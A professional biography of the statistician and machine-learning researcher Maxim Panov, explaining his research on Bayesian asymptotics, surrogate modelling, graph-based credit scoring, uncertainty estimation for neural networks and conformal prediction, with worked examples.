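# Maxim Panov: A Professional Biography

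## Education, statistical theory and engineering software

Maxim Panov is a statistician and machine-learning researcher. He studies uncertainty quantification, which means adding a number or a set of possible answers to a model's output to show how far a user can trust it. His staff page at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) lists four posts. He was a research scientist at Datadvance, a Moscow company that makes data-analysis software for engineers. In 2018 he became an assistant professor at the Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology (Skoltech) in Moscow, and from 2022 he led a group on AI theory and algorithms at the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. He is now an assistant professor of machine learning at MBZUAI, also in Abu Dhabi.

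### The posterior distribution and two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose a woman has moved to a new town and wants to know how long the bus to work takes. Before her first ride, she thinks it probably takes more than ten minutes and surely less than an hour. A Bayesian statistician expresses this idea as a probability distribution over the route's average travel time, called the prior. After each ride, averages that make the recorded times likely gain weight and the others lose it. The result is the posterior distribution, which is proportional to the prior multiplied by the likelihood, the probability of the recorded data under each candidate value. A wide posterior means that she still knows little about the average travel time.

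Even with a very narrow posterior, she cannot be sure when she will arrive tomorrow. Suppose single rides vary around the average by about six minutes because of traffic and red lights. Her estimate of the average is off by about three minutes after 4 rides and about twenty seconds after 400, since the error shrinks with the square root of the number of rides. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, and she can reduce it by recording more rides. The six-minute variation between rides remains however many she records. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. More data of the same kind cannot remove it, so she can only allow for it by leaving home earlier.

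### Education and the Bernstein–von Mises theorem

Panov took his bachelor's and master's degrees in applied mathematics at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT), and a doctorate in mathematical statistics at the Institute for Information Transmission Problems (IITP) of the Russian Academy of Sciences. The earliest entry on his page in dblp, a computer-science bibliography, is a 2011 conference paper with Alexander Tatarchuk, Vadim Mottl and David Windridge on pattern recognition from several kinds of data when some of the data are missing. By 2014 he belonged to PreMoLab, MIPT's research laboratory in predictive modelling and optimisation. He presented his theoretical work of those years in the talks *Semiparametric Bernstein–von Mises theorem* (2014), at a conference at IITP, and *Semiparametric Bayesian inference* (2015), at the PreMoLab seminar. His co-author on this work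 was Vladimir Spokoiny, a statistician at the Weierstrass Institute and Humboldt University in Berlin who was also affiliated with MIPT and IITP.

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem, named in those titles, connects frequentist and Bayesian statistics. A frequentist estimates an unknown parameter by maximum likelihood, choosing the value that makes the recorded data most probable, and gives the estimate a margin of error. A Bayesian computes a posterior. Under the theorem, the two results converge as the number of observations n grows and the influence of the prior disappears. The posterior approaches a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred near the maximum likelihood estimate, and its variance approaches the inverse of the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the data determine the parameter. In symbols, D₀(υ − υ̃) tends to the standard normal distribution, where υ is the vector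 of parameters drawn from the posterior, υ̃ is the maximum likelihood estimate and D₀² is the Fisher information matrix.

Katsevich (2023) explains in *Improved dimension dependence in the Bernstein-von Mises Theorem* that a region holding 95% of the posterior becomes, in the limit, a 95% confidence region in the frequentist sense, so even a statistician who distrusts priors can accept it. When the posterior is known to be nearly normal, its mean and variance are enough to draw the region.

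However, the classical theorem describes a limit in which n goes to infinity while the model, and with it the number of parameters p, stays fixed. It doesn't give the size of the error at n = 1,000, or show whether a model with hundreds of parameters is anywhere near the limit. Many applied problems are of this kind, with many parameters and little data.

In *Finite Sample Bernstein–von Mises Theorem for Semiparametric Problems* (2015), Panov and Spokoiny replaced the limit with an explicit error bound. Their setting is semiparametric, so the analyst is interested in a few target parameters, but the model also includes many others, called nuisance parameters. They also allowed the model to be wrong, in which case the "true" parameter value is the one that makes the model fit the real distribution best.

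Near its peak, the logarithm of the likelihood looks like a downward parabola, whose exponential is a bell curve. The posterior is therefore close to normal if the log-likelihood is close to a parabola over the region where most of the posterior probability lies. Panov and Spokoiny take a region of radius r₀ around the best-fitting value, show that almost no posterior probability lies outside it, and bound the departure from the parabola inside it by a quantity Δ. With probability at least 1 − 4e^(−x), where x is a large constant that the analyst chooses, the posterior probability of any set then lies between e^(−2Δ) and e^(2Δ) times its probability under the normal distribution, apart from corrections of order e^(−x).

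The accuracy of the normal approximation depends on the size of Δ. The region must have a squared radius r₀² of order p to contain most of the posterior's mass. In regular models, the curvature of the log-likelihood changes across this region by an amount of order r₀/√n. Multiplying that change by the squared radius gives the error of the quadratic approximation, which is of order r₀³/√n, or √(p³/n). For independent observations from one distribution, Panov and Spokoiny therefore obtain Δ = C√(p³/n), where C is a constant, so the normal approximation holds when p³ is small relative to n.

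With n = 100,000 observations and p = 10 parameters, p³/n is 0.01 and its square root is 0.1. If C were 1 (an assumption for illustration, since the constant depends on the model) and the e^(−x) terms were negligible, a region with 95% of the normal distribution would hold at least 78% of the posterior, a loose but still informative guarantee. With p = 50, the square root rises to about 1.12, and the same calculation guarantees only about 10% of the posterior, which is too little to be useful. Matching the accuracy of the ten-parameter case with 50 parameters would require 12.5 million observations, 125 times as many.

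The approximation may still be good even when the bound is too crude to guarantee it. Panov and Spokoiny therefore built an example in which the theorem fails once p reaches the order of n^(1/3), about 46 for n = 100,000. They divided n observations into p equal groups. Each observation is a count, such as breakdowns in a day, and follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of random events. The model has p unknown rates, which may differ between groups, each with an exponential prior. The target is the average of the logarithms of these rates. The true rate is 1/p in every group.

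The posterior for the target has a standard deviation of about √(p/n), as it should, but its centre is β/2 standard deviations away from the maximum likelihood estimate, where β = √(p³/n). (The printed theorem gives β as p³/n, but the proof has the square root, and the shift of β/2 follows from the proof.) The shift is a negligible 0.05 standard deviations for ten parameters, but 0.56 for fifty.

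This is because, with p = 50, each group has about 40 events (2,000 observations at a rate of 0.02), which puts the posterior mean for the logarithm of the rate about 1/80, or 0.0125, above the maximum likelihood estimate. Averaging over the fifty groups reduces the random error to about 0.022 but doesn't reduce this offset. The shift, measured in standard deviations, grows without bound if p³/n does, at least as long as p⁴ remains small relative to n^(3/2). Simulations with p = 10,000 and three values of β agreed with the calculation.

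The exponent three was already known before 2015. Subhashis Ghosal proved a result under the same condition in 2000 for one class of exponential models, and Stéphane Boucheron and Elisabeth Gassiat did so in 2009 for discrete distributions. Panov and Spokoiny made the result more general and added the error bound for a finite sample and the example where it fails. They also covered an infinite-dimensional nuisance parameter, such as an unknown smooth curve, by truncating the curve's expansion after finitely many terms and bounding the resulting error.

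The p³/n scaling is also not universal. In linear regression with normal noise and a non-informative prior, the posterior is exactly normal and p only has to be small relative to n, so 50 parameters with 100,000 observations are no trouble. Katsevich later proved that n much larger than p² is enough for generalised linear models, a broad class that includes logistic regression, up to a factor that depends on the model. For data that fall into p + 1 categories, this factor is at least √p, which brings the requirement back to p³. The Poisson example is also a generalised linear model, so the factor must grow there too, and the two results are compatible. Practitioners have to work out the factor for their own model.

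Spokoiny and Panov's *Accuracy of Gaussian approximation for high-dimensional posterior distributions* was published in the journal Bernoulli in 2025, having first been posted in 2019 as *Accuracy of Gaussian approximation in nonparametric Bernstein–von Mises Theorem*. For models with normal priors, they replaced the number of parameters with an "effective dimension". They also showed that the approximation error can fall to order 1/n for regions symmetric around a penalised maximum likelihood estimate.

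### Datadvance and GTApprox

Panov did this theoretical work while he was also at Datadvance, and the 2015 paper lists the company among his affiliations. The engineering problem there was different, but it also required a prediction with a reliable estimate of its error.

An engineer who wants the lightest safe wing panel has to evaluate thousands of candidate designs, and a physical simulation of each one is slow. A surrogate model is a faster approximation of the simulation. The engineer simulates a limited set of designs, then fits a function that reproduces their results and estimates those of the designs in between. The optimiser then uses this function instead of the simulation. In a region with no simulated designs, the surrogate still returns a number, but that number may be nonsense.

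Gaussian process regression fits such a function and estimates the error at every point. It treats the unknown function as random and assumes that its values at any collection of designs follow a joint normal distribution, with values at similar designs more highly correlated. Conditioning on the simulated values gives a posterior distribution for the value at a new design. Suppose the function has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before any data, and one simulation returns the value 2. For a new design whose correlation with the simulated one is ρ, the posterior mean is 2ρ and the variance is 1 − ρ². The prediction is therefore 1.8 with a standard deviation of 0.44 for a similar design with ρ = 0.9, but 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.99 for a dissimilar one with ρ = 0.1, which is hardly better than having no data. With many simulations, the same rule in matrix form gives the mean kᵀK⁻¹y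 and the variance k(x, x) − kᵀK⁻¹k, where y holds the simulated outputs, K the covariances among the simulated designs, k their covariances with the new design, and k(x, x) the new design's variance before any data.

This uncertainty is epistemic, since running another simulation nearby reduces it. It also depends on the assumed correlations. Once those are fixed, the variance does not depend on the outputs y, so a poor assumption about how the function varies produces wrong predictions with low estimated uncertainty.

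*GTApprox* (2016) describes the company's tool for building surrogates. Panov wrote the paper with Mikhail Belyaev, Evgeny Burnaev, Ermek Kapushev, Pavel Prikhodko, Dmitry Vetrov and Dmitry Yarotsky. The tool contains about a dozen techniques, from linear regression and splines to Gaussian processes, and runs inside pSeven, Datadvance's software platform, or as a separate Python module. It is meant to spare engineers from having to choose among these techniques. In the simpler mode, the program uses fixed rules to pick one, based on the size and dimension of the data and the user's requirements. In the slower mode, "smart selection", it searches for the technique and settings that give the smallest error on data held out from the fitting.

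That search also uses uncertainty. Each trial of a setting takes a lot of computation, so the program fits a surrogate to the errors recorded so far, then tries the setting with the largest expected improvement over the best one. Suppose the best error so far is 10, and one candidate has a predicted error of 9.9, give or take 0.1, while another has a predicted error of 11, give or take 3. The expected improvements are about 0.11 and 0.76. The program tries the second candidate, despite its worse predicted error, because that prediction is much less certain. The same reasoning applies when an engineer searches for a good wing design.

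Belyaev and colleagues compared GTApprox with the Python libraries scikit-learn, XGBoost and GPy on 430 tests built from 31 problems, with training sets of 5 to 30,000 points and up to 20 input variables. GTApprox was much more accurate overall, except on very noisy problems, where linear and tree-based methods did slightly better. It could also take minutes to fit a model, while scikit-learn and XGBoost typically took a fraction of a second. The comparison somewhat favors GTApprox because all the libraries ran with default settings, and Belyaev and colleagues acknowledged that the other libraries are meant for specialists who choose and tune a method themselves.

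The industrial cases are more informative, partly because Gaussian processes play a modest part in them. For the Airbus A350 XWB, the team modelled the reserve factors of stiffened composite panels. In the simplest case, a reserve factor is the ratio of the stress a panel can bear to the stress applied to it. The factors depend on 20 parameters and change discontinuously in places. A mixture of local models, trained on 200,000 points, met the target of an error under 5% for at least 95% of the points near the critical value of 1, and became part of the process for sizing the aircraft's composite boxes. A helicopter project needed 4,152 separate models of the loads on structural parts, and some had to be built from a single data point. GTApprox selected a constant for 2,877 of them and a Gaussian process for 440.

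In a third case, on aerodynamics, a standard Gaussian process from scikit-learn took 1,800 seconds to fit 2,026 points and produced physically meaningless valleys in the response. Belyaev and colleagues attributed the valleys to the model's assumption that the function behaves the same way everywhere, although the data had gaps and the response rose steeply in one region. A technique that used the grid structure of the data took 10 seconds and produced no valleys.

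Panov won the Moscow Government Prize for Young Scientists for this work, sharing it with Burnaev, who led the project, and Alexey Zaytsev. According to Skoltech, their project on predictive analytics for industrial, biomedical and financial data won in the category for the transmission, storage, processing and protection of information. The prize was worth one million roubles, which the members of a winning team split equally. Panov said at the time that the results had gone into software that Datadvance developed and sold, and named Airbus, Porsche and the seed company Limagrain among its users. He also thanked colleagues at Skoltech, IITP and Datadvance, without whom he thought such products would have been impossible. Skoltech describes the award as one for achievements in 2017, while MBZUAI dates it 2018. Most likely the work was done in 2017 and the city presented the prize in 2018.

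## Skoltech and the Statistical Machine Learning group

Skoltech is a graduate university in Moscow that teaches technological subjects in English. It dates from 2011 and collaborated with its founding partner, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, until 2022, according to its *Annual Report 2022*. When Panov won the Moscow Government prize, Skoltech listed him as a research scientist at its centre for computational and data-intensive science. As an assistant professor from 2018, he led the Statistical Machine Learning group. MBZUAI credits him with a Skoltech Faculty Excellence Award for 2022.

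The group's early papers, as dblp lists them, deal largely with networks, active learning and uncertainty. In active learning, a program selects the examples that are worth labelling or simulating. In 2018, Evgenii Tsymbalov, Panov and Alexander Shapeev used dropout to make this choice. Dropout switches off random parts of a neural network, and if the predictions for an example vary widely between runs, the training data probably contained too few similar examples. Tsymbalov, Kirill Fedyanin and Panov then studied dropout as a measure of uncertainty in *Dropout Strikes Back* (2020). Fedyanin had joined Skoltech as a research engineer in 2019. The group later took up text models with Artem Shelmanov and Alexander Panchenko. Tsymbalov was a doctoral student of Shapeev's, according to his *Thesis Changes Log* (2020), but Panov supervised Aleksandr Rubashevskii, who defended a thesis on active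 learning and fact-checking in December 2024, according to Skoltech's notice of the defence.

### Credit scoring from bank transfers

When someone applies for a loan, the bank estimates how likely they are to stop paying, usually from their own record. In *EWS-GCN* (2020), Ivan Sukharev, Valentina Shumovskaia, Fedyanin, Panov and Dmitry Berestnev tested whether data on money transfers between clients improves this estimate. Panov said they wanted to know whether the proverb "Tell me who your friends are" holds for finances. The data came from "a large European bank", most likely Sberbank. Sukharev, Fedyanin and Berestnev worked in its risk modelling department, and LARSS, a Skoltech laboratory, lists Panov's work on graph neural networks for banking as a joint project of Skoltech and Sberbank.

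The team treated the clients as nodes of a graph, with an edge between two clients if money had passed between them. This gave about 100 million nodes and 10 billion edges. For each applicant, they used only direct neighbours and neighbours' neighbours, randomly sampled to at most 500 clients. The transactions came from the most recent year. The model predicted whether the applicant would miss several payments in a row within six months of applying.

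The first component is a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one item at a time. It turns a client's card purchases into a list of 60 numbers and does the same with the transfers between each pair of clients. The model then combines each client's list with their neighbours' lists, using only the transfers to determine each neighbour's weight.

Suppose an applicant has three neighbours, and their transfers produce scores of 3, 1 and −2. The model sets the negative score to zero and divides the others by their sum, giving weights of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. If the neighbours' own values are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.9, the aggregate is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7, and the third neighbour has no influence. In symbols, the aggregate for client i is Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is neighbour j's value, αᵢⱼ = max(0, sᵢⱼ) / Σₗ max(0, sᵢₗ), and sᵢⱼ is the score from the transfers. The model repeats this calculation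 with separate weights for every position in the list, so a neighbour can influence some positions and not others.

A small learned component (a gated recurrent unit) merges the aggregate with the applicant's own list. The whole step runs three times so that information from the neighbours' neighbours reaches the applicant, and it uses the same parameters each time to keep the model small. A final layer turns the result into a risk of default.

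Sukharev and colleagues trained six models on 500,000 loan applications and tested them on 50,000 from other clients, leaving three months between the training and test periods. They evaluated the models by ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen client who repaid. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Model | Information used | ROC AUC |
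|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (decision trees) | Summary statistics for one client | 0.8638 |
| E.T.-RNN (recurrent network) | Raw transactions of one client | 0.8775 |
| LightGBM | Summary statistics for the client and the graph | 0.8830 |
| GAT (graph network) | Graph with clients' transactions | 0.8875 |
| EGNN (graph network) | Graph with clients' transactions and transfers | 0.8885 |
| EWS-GCN | Graph with clients' transactions and transfers | 0.8926 |

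The results support the proverb, but the effect is modest. The best single-client model ranks 12.25% of the pairs wrongly, compared with 10.74% for EWS-GCN, which is about an eighth fewer mistakes. EGNN, which also uses the graph, achieves nearly three quarters of this gain, so most of it comes from using the graph at all. EWS-GCN's remaining lead of 0.004 over EGNN is about twice its standard error if the two models' errors are independent. Sukharev and colleagues argue that even this difference matters to a bank with millions of clients.

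The training procedure mattered more than the design. The team first trained the recurrent network to predict default from a single client's purchases, then attached it to the graph model and trained the two together. Without the first step, EWS-GCN scored 0.8620, below EGNN's 0.8655 under the same conditions. Both did worse than the recurrent network that used no graph. So the transfers helped only when the model started with a good summary of each client.

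In a talk, *Link Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, Panov described a related project by the same five people. The task was to predict whether two clients would exchange money in the next three months. A standard formula based on shared neighbours reached a ROC AUC of about 0.65. A recurrent network that used only the past transfers between the two clients reached 0.81, and combining it with a graph network raised this to almost 0.86. The team also used the predicted links as weights in a credit-scoring model. Panov called that result "not that impressive" but useful, given the number of clients. He advised testing against strong simple models and warned that attention mechanisms, which weight the neighbours in a graph network, can be brittle.

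EWS-GCN depends on such a mechanism, and Panov was cautious about using it. In Skoltech's *Tell me who your friends are*, a 2021 article about the study, he explained that complex neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial attacks, deliberate changes to the input that produce a wrong output. A borrower might, for example, arrange a few transfers with reliable payers to get a better score. The team didn't know how vulnerable their model was to such attacks, so, Panov said, "we cannot use it in the production process at the moment".

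### Uncertainty from a single trained network

A credit model returns a score even for an applicant unlike anyone in the training data, just as a surrogate model returns a prediction for a design far from those simulated. Image classifiers have the same problem. They can assign a probability close to 1 to one class when the picture shows something that belongs to none of them. One remedy is to train an ensemble of, say, five networks and see where they disagree, but that takes about five times as much computation.

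*Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2022, proposed NUQ, a method that needs only one network and works on one that is already trained. Panov wrote the paper with Nikita Kotelevskii, Aleksandr Artemenkov, Fedyanin, Fedor Noskov, Alexander Fishkov, Shelmanov, Artem Vazhentsev and Aleksandr Petiushko. By the time of the conference, Panov and Fedyanin were at the Technology Innovation Institute, while five of the others had Skoltech affiliations.

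NUQ begins with the embedding, the list of numbers that the network computes for an input in one of its last layers. Inputs that the network treats as similar have embeddings close together. NUQ stores the embeddings of all the training examples and finds the ones nearest to a new input's embedding.

It then estimates the class probabilities from these neighbours. With two classes, labelled 0 and 1, the estimated probability of class 1 is

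η̂(x) = Σᵢ K(x − xᵢ)yᵢ / Σᵢ K(x − xᵢ),

where x is the new embedding, xᵢ and yᵢ are the embedding and label of training example i, and K is a kernel, a function that gives close examples a large weight and distant ones almost none. If η̂ is 0.8, the best guess is class 1, and it will be wrong about 20% of the time even if the estimate is exact. This is the aleatoric part of the uncertainty, min{η̂, 1 − η̂}.

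The estimate itself may also be off, and the more so the fewer training examples there are nearby. For a large training set its error is approximately normal, with variance

τ²(x) = C · η̂(1 − η̂) / (N · p(x)),

where N is the number of training examples, p(x) is their density around x and C is a constant that depends on the kernel. An error in the probability adds at most twice its own size to the chance of a wrong answer, and a normal error has an average size of √(2/π) standard deviations. Adding the two parts gives the total uncertainty:

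U(x) = min{η̂, 1 − η̂} + 2√(2/π) · τ(x).

The second term is the epistemic part. For more than two classes, NUQ replaces the first term with one minus the largest class probability. In the second term, it uses the largest value of η̂(1 − η̂) among the classes.

If the kernel counts every example within a fixed distance equally and ignores the rest, the variance is η̂(1 − η̂)/m, where m is the number of examples within that distance. Suppose the classes are cats and dogs. An ordinary photo has 100 training photos nearby, 80 of them cats, so its uncertainty is 0.20 + 0.06 = 0.26. An infrared photo has only five nearby, four of them cats. The estimated probability of a cat is again 0.8, but the uncertainty is 0.20 + 0.29 = 0.49. A blurred photo with 50 cats and 50 dogs nearby gets 0.50 + 0.08 = 0.58. The uncertainty is mostly epistemic for the infrared photo and mostly aleatoric for the blurred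 one.

However, the formula can miss epistemic uncertainty. If all the nearby examples are cats, η̂(1 − η̂) is zero and so is the epistemic term, even if there is only one such example. A smoother kernel makes this less likely but can't rule it out when NUQ uses only a few neighbours.

Kotelevskii and colleagues mainly tested whether the epistemic term could detect images from outside the training distribution. They again measured ROC AUC, here on a scale of 0 to 100, which is the chance that a foreign image gets a higher uncertainty than a familiar one. They first trained a network on CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs in 100 classes. With house numbers as the foreign images, NUQ scored 89.7, an ensemble of five networks 82.9, and the network's own highest class probability 79.7. But DDU, an earlier method that fits one normal distribution to the embeddings of each class, scored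 89.6, and its scores were just as close to NUQ's on the two other foreign datasets. The similar results are not surprising, because NUQ also took its density p(x) from one normal distribution per class in this experiment.

The methods differ more on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. Here NUQ estimated the density with a kernel. It scored 82.4 on images from classes that ImageNet doesn't contain, against 75.8 for the next best method and 74.1 for DDU. The highest class probability scored 28.2, far worse than chance, so the network typically gave these unknown objects a higher probability than familiar ones. On drawings, sculptures and other artistic versions of ImageNet classes, NUQ scored 99.5 and the next best method 85.8. The network was trained on these classes, so high uncertainty here shows that the image has an unfamiliar style, and the predicted class may still be right.

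NUQ also adds little computing time. Fitting it to ImageNet took 28 minutes after 49 hours of training, and it added 21 seconds to the network's 225 seconds on the test images. In tests on text with little training data, it matched or beat the highest class probability, while DDU sometimes did worse.

Kotelevskii and colleagues set out several limits of their method. The derivation relies on a large-sample approximation and assumes that new data differ only in which inputs occur, so that a given input has the same class probabilities as before. No universal rule exists for setting the kernel's width, so they chose the width that gave the best classification accuracy and assumed that it would also suit foreign inputs. The embeddings must also keep different inputs apart, so the team trained the network with an extra constraint. Without it, the score on house numbers fell from 89.7 to 86.8.

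The choice of density estimate may be the most awkward of these in practice. On CIFAR-100, replacing the normal distributions with a Gaussian kernel lowered the score on house numbers from 89.7 to 84.4, and on a set of smooth synthetic images from 96.8 to 85.5. On ImageNet, the kernel did better. A user who doesn't know what the unfamiliar inputs will look like has no obvious way to choose between the two estimates.

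NUQ's formula describes the uncertainty of the classifier built from neighbours, not that of the network. On CIFAR-100 the two chose the same class for 97.5% of the images, and most disagreements occurred where NUQ's aleatoric uncertainty was very high, so its scores are a reasonable guide to the network's errors, at least on that dataset.

A program can use such a score to decide when to leave a case to a human expert. Kotelevskii and colleagues studied a version of NUQ that weighs the risk of error against a fixed penalty for abstaining. They proved that, under mild conditions, it approaches the best possible rule as the training set grows, but they left the exact rate of convergence to future work. In a small simulation, it did better than a rule without the epistemic term where data were scarce, but it abstained too often where the labels contained no noise.

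### Finding the topics of documents

Panov also continued to work on statistical theory. *Assigning Topics to Documents by Successive Projections*, which he wrote with Olga Klopp, Suzanne Sigalla and Alexandre Tsybakov, appeared in the Annals of Statistics in 2023. It presents an algorithm that estimates from word counts alone how much of each document belongs to each topic, for example 75% politics and 25% finance. The algorithm assumes that every topic has at least one document devoted entirely to it. With three topics, the documents then lie, apart from random noise, in a triangle whose corners are these pure documents. The algorithm finds the corners one at a time by picking the most extreme point, then calculates every other document's mixture from its position. If the topics are distinct enough and the documents long enough, the typical error per document shrinks with the square root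 of the document's length, so quadrupling the length halves the error. No method can do substantially better in the worst case. The error bound hardly depends on the size of the dictionary. For 1,000 documents, going from 5,000 to 10,000 words raises it by about 3%. In the paper's simulations, the error of Latent Dirichlet Allocation, the standard method, grew significantly with the size of the dictionary.

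## The move to Abu Dhabi: TII, MBZUAI and his collaborators

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) and MBZUAI are in Masdar City, a district of Abu Dhabi. TII is a government research institute that develops technology, including the Falcon language models. MBZUAI is a university for artificial intelligence, where professors teach and supervise students as well as doing research.

Panov led TII's AI theory and algorithms group from 2022, but the date of his move to MBZUAI is unclear. *Conformal Prediction for Federated Uncertainty Quantification Under Label Shift* (Plassier, Makni and colleagues, 2023) lists him at TII with an MBZUAI e-mail address. *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Kotelevskii and Panov, 2024) lists him only at MBZUAI, so he probably moved in 2023 or 2024. His MBZUAI staff page does not give his start date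 there, his end dates at TII and Skoltech, or a reason for the move.

While at TII, Panov shared the Best Paper Runner-up award at the 2023 conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI, *Awards*, 2023). He received it with Mohamed El Amine Seddik, Malik Tiomoko, Alexis Decurninge and Maxime Guillaud for a theoretical paper, *Learning from Low Rank Tensor Data* (Seddik, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2023). They studied data in the form of tensors, which are tables with more than two dimensions. A 100 × 100 × 10 table has 100,000 entries, but if it has the simplest structure (rank one), 210 numbers are enough to describe it. Knowing that the data have such a structure helps to separate them from noise. The team calculated how many classification errors this avoids for a simple linear classifier.

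### Conformal prediction

Much of Panov's work in Abu Dhabi concerns conformal prediction. NUQ gives each input an uncertainty score, but the user has to decide what score is too high. Conformal prediction instead produces a set of answers that contains the true one with a probability the user chooses.

Suppose a model identifies skin conditions from photos, and a doctor wants sets that miss the true condition at most 10% of the time. The procedure has four steps:

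1. Set aside 99 photos with known diagnoses that played no part in training. These are the calibration data.
2. Give each photo a score, such as one minus the probability that the model assigned to the true condition. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new photo, include every condition whose score would be at most 0.85, which means a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives eczema 0.60, psoriasis 0.25, ringworm 0.10 and acne 0.05, the set is eczema and psoriasis.

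The new photo's true condition also has a score, which the doctor doesn't know. If the new photo comes from the same population as the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set contains the true condition whenever the rank is 90 or lower, so the probability is 90%, assuming no ties. With n calibration points and an error rate α, the threshold is the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The probability that the set contains the true answer, called the coverage, is then at least 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n + 1).

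This holds even if the model is bad, though the sets will then be large. But the 90% is an average over possible calibration samples. For any one sample of 99 photos, coverage typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points, and for a sample of 50 by about four.

### Data held by separate parties

In federated learning, several parties, such as clinics that aren't allowed to share patients' photos, train a model together without sending their data to each other or to a central server. Each clinic has its own calibration data. A small clinic would like to use the others' data too, but their patients may differ from its own.

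Suppose two thirds of the clinics' combined calibration photos show eczema and one third show psoriasis, which the model finds harder to classify. At the common threshold, the sets contain the right answer for 98% of the eczema photos and 74% of the psoriasis photos, which is 90% overall. At a clinic where 80% of the patients have psoriasis and the rest have eczema, coverage is only 0.2 × 98% + 0.8 × 74%, or about 79%. This is an example of label shift, in which class frequencies differ between parties but photos of any one class look the same everywhere.

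Plassier and colleagues corrected for it by reweighting the scores, building on earlier work by Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas. The weight of class y is

w(y) = P\*(y) / P_cal(y),

where P\*(y) is its frequency at the clinic in question and P_cal(y) its frequency in the combined calibration data. Here eczema photos get a weight of 0.2 / 0.667 = 0.3 and psoriasis photos 0.8 / 0.333 = 2.4. With 600 eczema and 300 psoriasis photos, the total weights are 180 and 720, so the weighted data have the clinic's own mix of 20% and 80%. The threshold is now the score below which 90% of the weight lies. It is higher than before. If it covers all the eczema photos and 87.5% of the psoriasis photos, the clinic gets its 90%.

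The method also weights the new photo. Because the photo's diagnosis is unknown, the method tries each possible diagnosis in turn, giving the photo that diagnosis's weight and the highest possible score. The threshold therefore varies slightly between diagnoses.

Computing this correction exactly requires summing over every ordering of the calibration points, which is feasible only for tiny datasets. Plassier and colleagues avoided the sum by drawing a random subset of about half the data so that it behaves like a sample from one mixed population. They proved that the coverage then differs from the target by order (log N)/N for N calibration points, as long as the largest weight stays bounded and each party has enough data. But the constants are large. With a largest weight of 2.4, the bound is about 1.4 percentage points for 40,000 calibration points but about 50 for 900, which guarantees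 almost nothing.

In practice, the clinics also have to estimate the class frequencies by counting the labels in their training data. This may be the weakest part of the guarantee. One term in the bound on the resulting error is 6/√M, where M is the clinic's number of training examples. Even with 3,600 examples, this term is ten percentage points. Plassier and colleagues recommend estimating the frequencies for groups of similar parties, which gives more stable weights.

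The clinics still have to find the threshold without collecting all their scores in one place. A quantile is the value q that minimises the average "pinball loss". For a 90% quantile, this loss is 0.9 for every unit q is below a score and 0.1 for every unit it is above one, so the average is lowest when 90% of the scores are below q. Each clinic can therefore work out from its own scores whether to move q up or down. It adds random noise to the calculation and sends the change to a server, which combines the changes and starts another round. The noise provides differential privacy, which limits how much an outsider can learn about any single record.

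More noise increases privacy but makes the threshold less reliable. To bring the coverage error down to order (log N)/N, the theory also requires the number of rounds to grow like N⁴, which is a trillion for 1,000 calibration points. So the evidence for the full private method is mainly experimental.

Plassier and colleagues compared their method, DP-FedCP, with two simpler ones. One used only the target party's calibration data, and the other combined all parties' data without weights. They aimed for 90% coverage throughout and repeated each main experiment 1,000 times with different samples.

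- In a simulation with three classes, one party had 1,000 calibration points, 80% of them from the first class. The target party had 50 points and mostly saw the third class. The unweighted threshold reflected the larger party's data, and the threshold from 50 points was unstable. DP-FedCP did almost as well as a method that knew the exact class frequencies.
- On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, each of ten parties drew 55% of its data from a different class. The target party again had 50 calibration points. Both simpler methods did significantly worse than DP-FedCP.
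- On ImageNet, the team sorted 1,000 classes by how badly the model did on them. Ten parties with 3,950 points each drew 90% of their data from the easier half, while the target party had 500 points and drew 90% from the harder half. DP-FedCP reached valid coverage and the alternatives did not.

These results show that the correction works when its assumption holds. The team created the parties by splitting a single dataset so that only the class frequencies differed. Real clinics also have different cameras and patients, so a photo of psoriasis from one clinic may not look like one from another, and reweighting by class doesn't correct for that.

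### Coverage for particular kinds of input

Even without label shift, a method with 90% coverage overall can cover some inputs much more often than others. In the bus example, suppose a model predicts each ride's duration, and its error is below 12 minutes for 90% of rush-hour rides and below 3 minutes for 90% of evening rides. Ordinary conformal prediction with the absolute error as its score gives every ride the same margin, say 8 minutes. That margin is too narrow at rush hour and wider than necessary in the evening, although the overall coverage is right.

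Without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee the chosen coverage for every input and still produce useful sets. Plassier, Fishkov and colleagues (2025) aimed to approximate such coverage in *Rectifying Conformity Scores for Better Conditional Coverage*. Their method, Rectified Conformal Prediction (RCP), splits the calibration data in two. It trains a second model on one part to predict the 90% quantile of the score for each input. It then divides each score in the other part by this prediction, or subtracts the prediction from it, and runs ordinary conformal prediction on the adjusted scores. With division, if the predicted quantiles for two inputs are 12 and 3 minutes and the threshold for the adjusted score is 1.1, the margins are 13.2 and 3.3 minutes.

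The overall guarantee of 90% survives even if the predicted quantiles are bad, because the last step is ordinary conformal prediction. Coverage for particular inputs does depend on them. The team showed this on simulated data by replacing more and more of the true quantile with noise:

| Share of noise in the quantile estimate | Coverage for the worst-covered tenth of inputs |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
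| One third | 84% |
| Two thirds | 75% |
| All | 59% |

Plassier and colleagues also bounded the error for a given input. Apart from the errors in the predicted quantiles, the bound is mostly the term L/(4√(n + 2)), where n is the size of the second part of the calibration data. L is 1 if the adjusted scores have the same distribution for every input, and larger otherwise. With n = 1,024 and L = 1, the term is 0.8 percentage points.

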